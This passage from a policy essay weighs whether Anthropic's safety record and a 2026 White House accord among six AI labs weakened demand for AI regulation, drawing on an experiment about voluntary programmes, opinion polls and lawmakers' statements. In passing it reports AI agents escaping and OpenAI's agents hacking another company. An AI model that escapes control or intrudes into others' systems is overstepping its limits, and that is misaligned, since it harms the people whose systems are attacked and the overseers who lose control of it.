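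These pledges are some evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since companies that once differed over safety were at least making similar promises. But companies had always been willing to govern themselves, so the pledges are weak evidence that legislators or the public accepted self-governance.

### Experiments with voluntary programmes

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether private regulation, meaning companies' voluntary efforts to restrain their own behaviour, weakens the demand for environmental law. They suspected that an industry could use modest promises to head off stricter laws. Their experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes.

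Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The result is most striking for activists and officials, who might be expected to see through a small concession because they work on the subject. The experiments are therefore good evidence that informed people see decent voluntary conduct as reducing the need for law, which is the inference behind the legitimization thesis.

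However, the findings support a version of the thesis in which Anthropic matters less. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the voluntary programme, but for most of its history Anthropic offered a contrast with its competitors. A legislator who heard that one lab was unusually careful also learned that the others were less careful, which is a reason to regulate them. The accord is much closer to the condition that produced the strongest effect, because rivals with very different reputations made the same promises, but it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

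The findings may not fully apply to AI. People have long experience of pollution, and regulators can measure it, so a promise to reduce emissions has a fairly clear meaning. A promise to monitor whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended is harder for an outsider to check. That might lead people to rely more on the company's word or to discount it. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, discounted assurances involving METR, objecting that it "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

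An experiment also tests the voluntary programme in isolation, whereas Americans who read about the accord in 2026 had also heard about escaped AI agents, researchers resigning in protest and lawsuits. That news could easily outweigh a reassuring promise. Even if the promise changes what participants say, it may not change how they vote.

Even a small effect could matter in Congress, though. In a hypothetical case, 62 senators are ready to support an AI bill that needs 60 votes to end debate. If a voluntary accord changes the mind of one supporter in twenty, about three senators drop out, and the bill fails with 59. A shift of that size in public support would barely show in national polls. The thesis could therefore be true in Congress, where it matters most, even when public concern about AI is high.

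### What Americans told pollsters

Public concern was high. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, nine days after the signing, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In September, 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, which reported the Quinnipiac result, compared five surveys and found in each that more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

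The conduct of responsible labs had calmed the public little, if at all. The agreement between the parties also counts against Sacks's account of an organised scare, because a campaign would have had to persuade Republicans whose president was telling them not to worry. Advocacy and news coverage may still have raised the numbers.

But neither poll result measures how many people would accept self-governance. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a law, or might be happy for the labs to slow down voluntarily, as Sacks suggested. Someone afraid of extinction might trust Anthropic more than Congress to prevent it. The polls also cannot show what opinion would have been if no lab had been careful. If the 64 percent would otherwise have been 70 percent, the labs' good behaviour reassured some people.

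Researchers could test this directly using the method of the environmental study. They could tell one randomly chosen group about Anthropic's safety policy, a second about the accord and a third about neither, then ask everyone whether they supported a binding law. Lower support in the first group than in the third would be evidence for the thesis as it applies to Anthropic. Lower support only in the second group would suggest that industry agreements weaken demand for law but one lab's reputation does not.

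Hashim and Irwin concluded in mid-October that "voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that no amount of campaign money could overcome this. Hashim favours such regulation himself, and the November results cannot confirm the claim. The accord did not stop some politicians from pursuing regulation or lawsuits, which gives the claim some support. Abdul El-Sayed, who went on to win a Senate seat in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month over alleged harm to children. Duball reports that state legislatures kept writing rules for chatbots and automated decisions.

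Experts outside the companies were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said it was crucial that the labs' intentions matched the public interest. Jia's condition is more compatible with the thesis than his scepticism suggests. If good intentions are what matter, a lab known for them could reassure people who would not trust the industry as a whole. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs could reduce the risks.

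### A good name or a dislike of regulation

People can accept self-governance because a particular lab has earned their trust, or because they dislike regulation and would accept almost any alternative to it. Only the first reason supports the legitimization thesis. It is hard to tell from a single statement which reason someone has, but the two produce different evidence over time.

If Anthropic's conduct had won people over to self-governance, they would have wanted less law after becoming familiar with it than before. The accord's most important supporters show no such change. Trump and Sacks had both fought state AI laws in 2025 and wanted very little oversight, so the accord was a small move towards it for both men. Outside government, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation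 standard. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours private arrangements over government rules, whether or not an AI lab has behaved carefully.

A senator who accepted self-governance because they trusted Anthropic's record would also have reason to ask more of a company with a worse one. The White House set the same terms for all six signatories, including OpenAI, whose agents had hacked another company two months before the accord. Officials may have thought equal treatment was the only way to get everyone to sign, but the uniform terms still suggest that the arrangement did not depend on how well any company had behaved.

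Two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic, the White House went ahead with the accord's deadlines. This suggests that acceptance of self-governance did not rest on Anthropic's reputation, which had suffered. The evidence is consistent with the rest but modest, since an administration that had announced the agreement with such ceremony was unlikely to cancel it over an open letter, and the letter was about only one of the six companies.

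Anthropic's reputation could have made the difference for legislators who had no fixed view of AI law and might have voted for a bill if the labs had looked more reckless. These legislators are less visible because they may never have explained their decisions in public. The absence of examples is therefore only weak evidence against the thesis in Congress, where bills die with little public discussion. It is stronger evidence in California and New York, whose legislators discussed the labs' voluntary policies and wrote them into law.

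There will be a better opportunity to find such legislators in January 2027, when a new Congress meets under Democratic leaders who have promised to regulate AI, and the six companies are due to adopt their minimum standards. If members who had favoured a law then cite the accord as a reason to wait, that will be the kind of evidence the thesis has lacked. Their comments about Anthropic would show whether its name influenced their decision.
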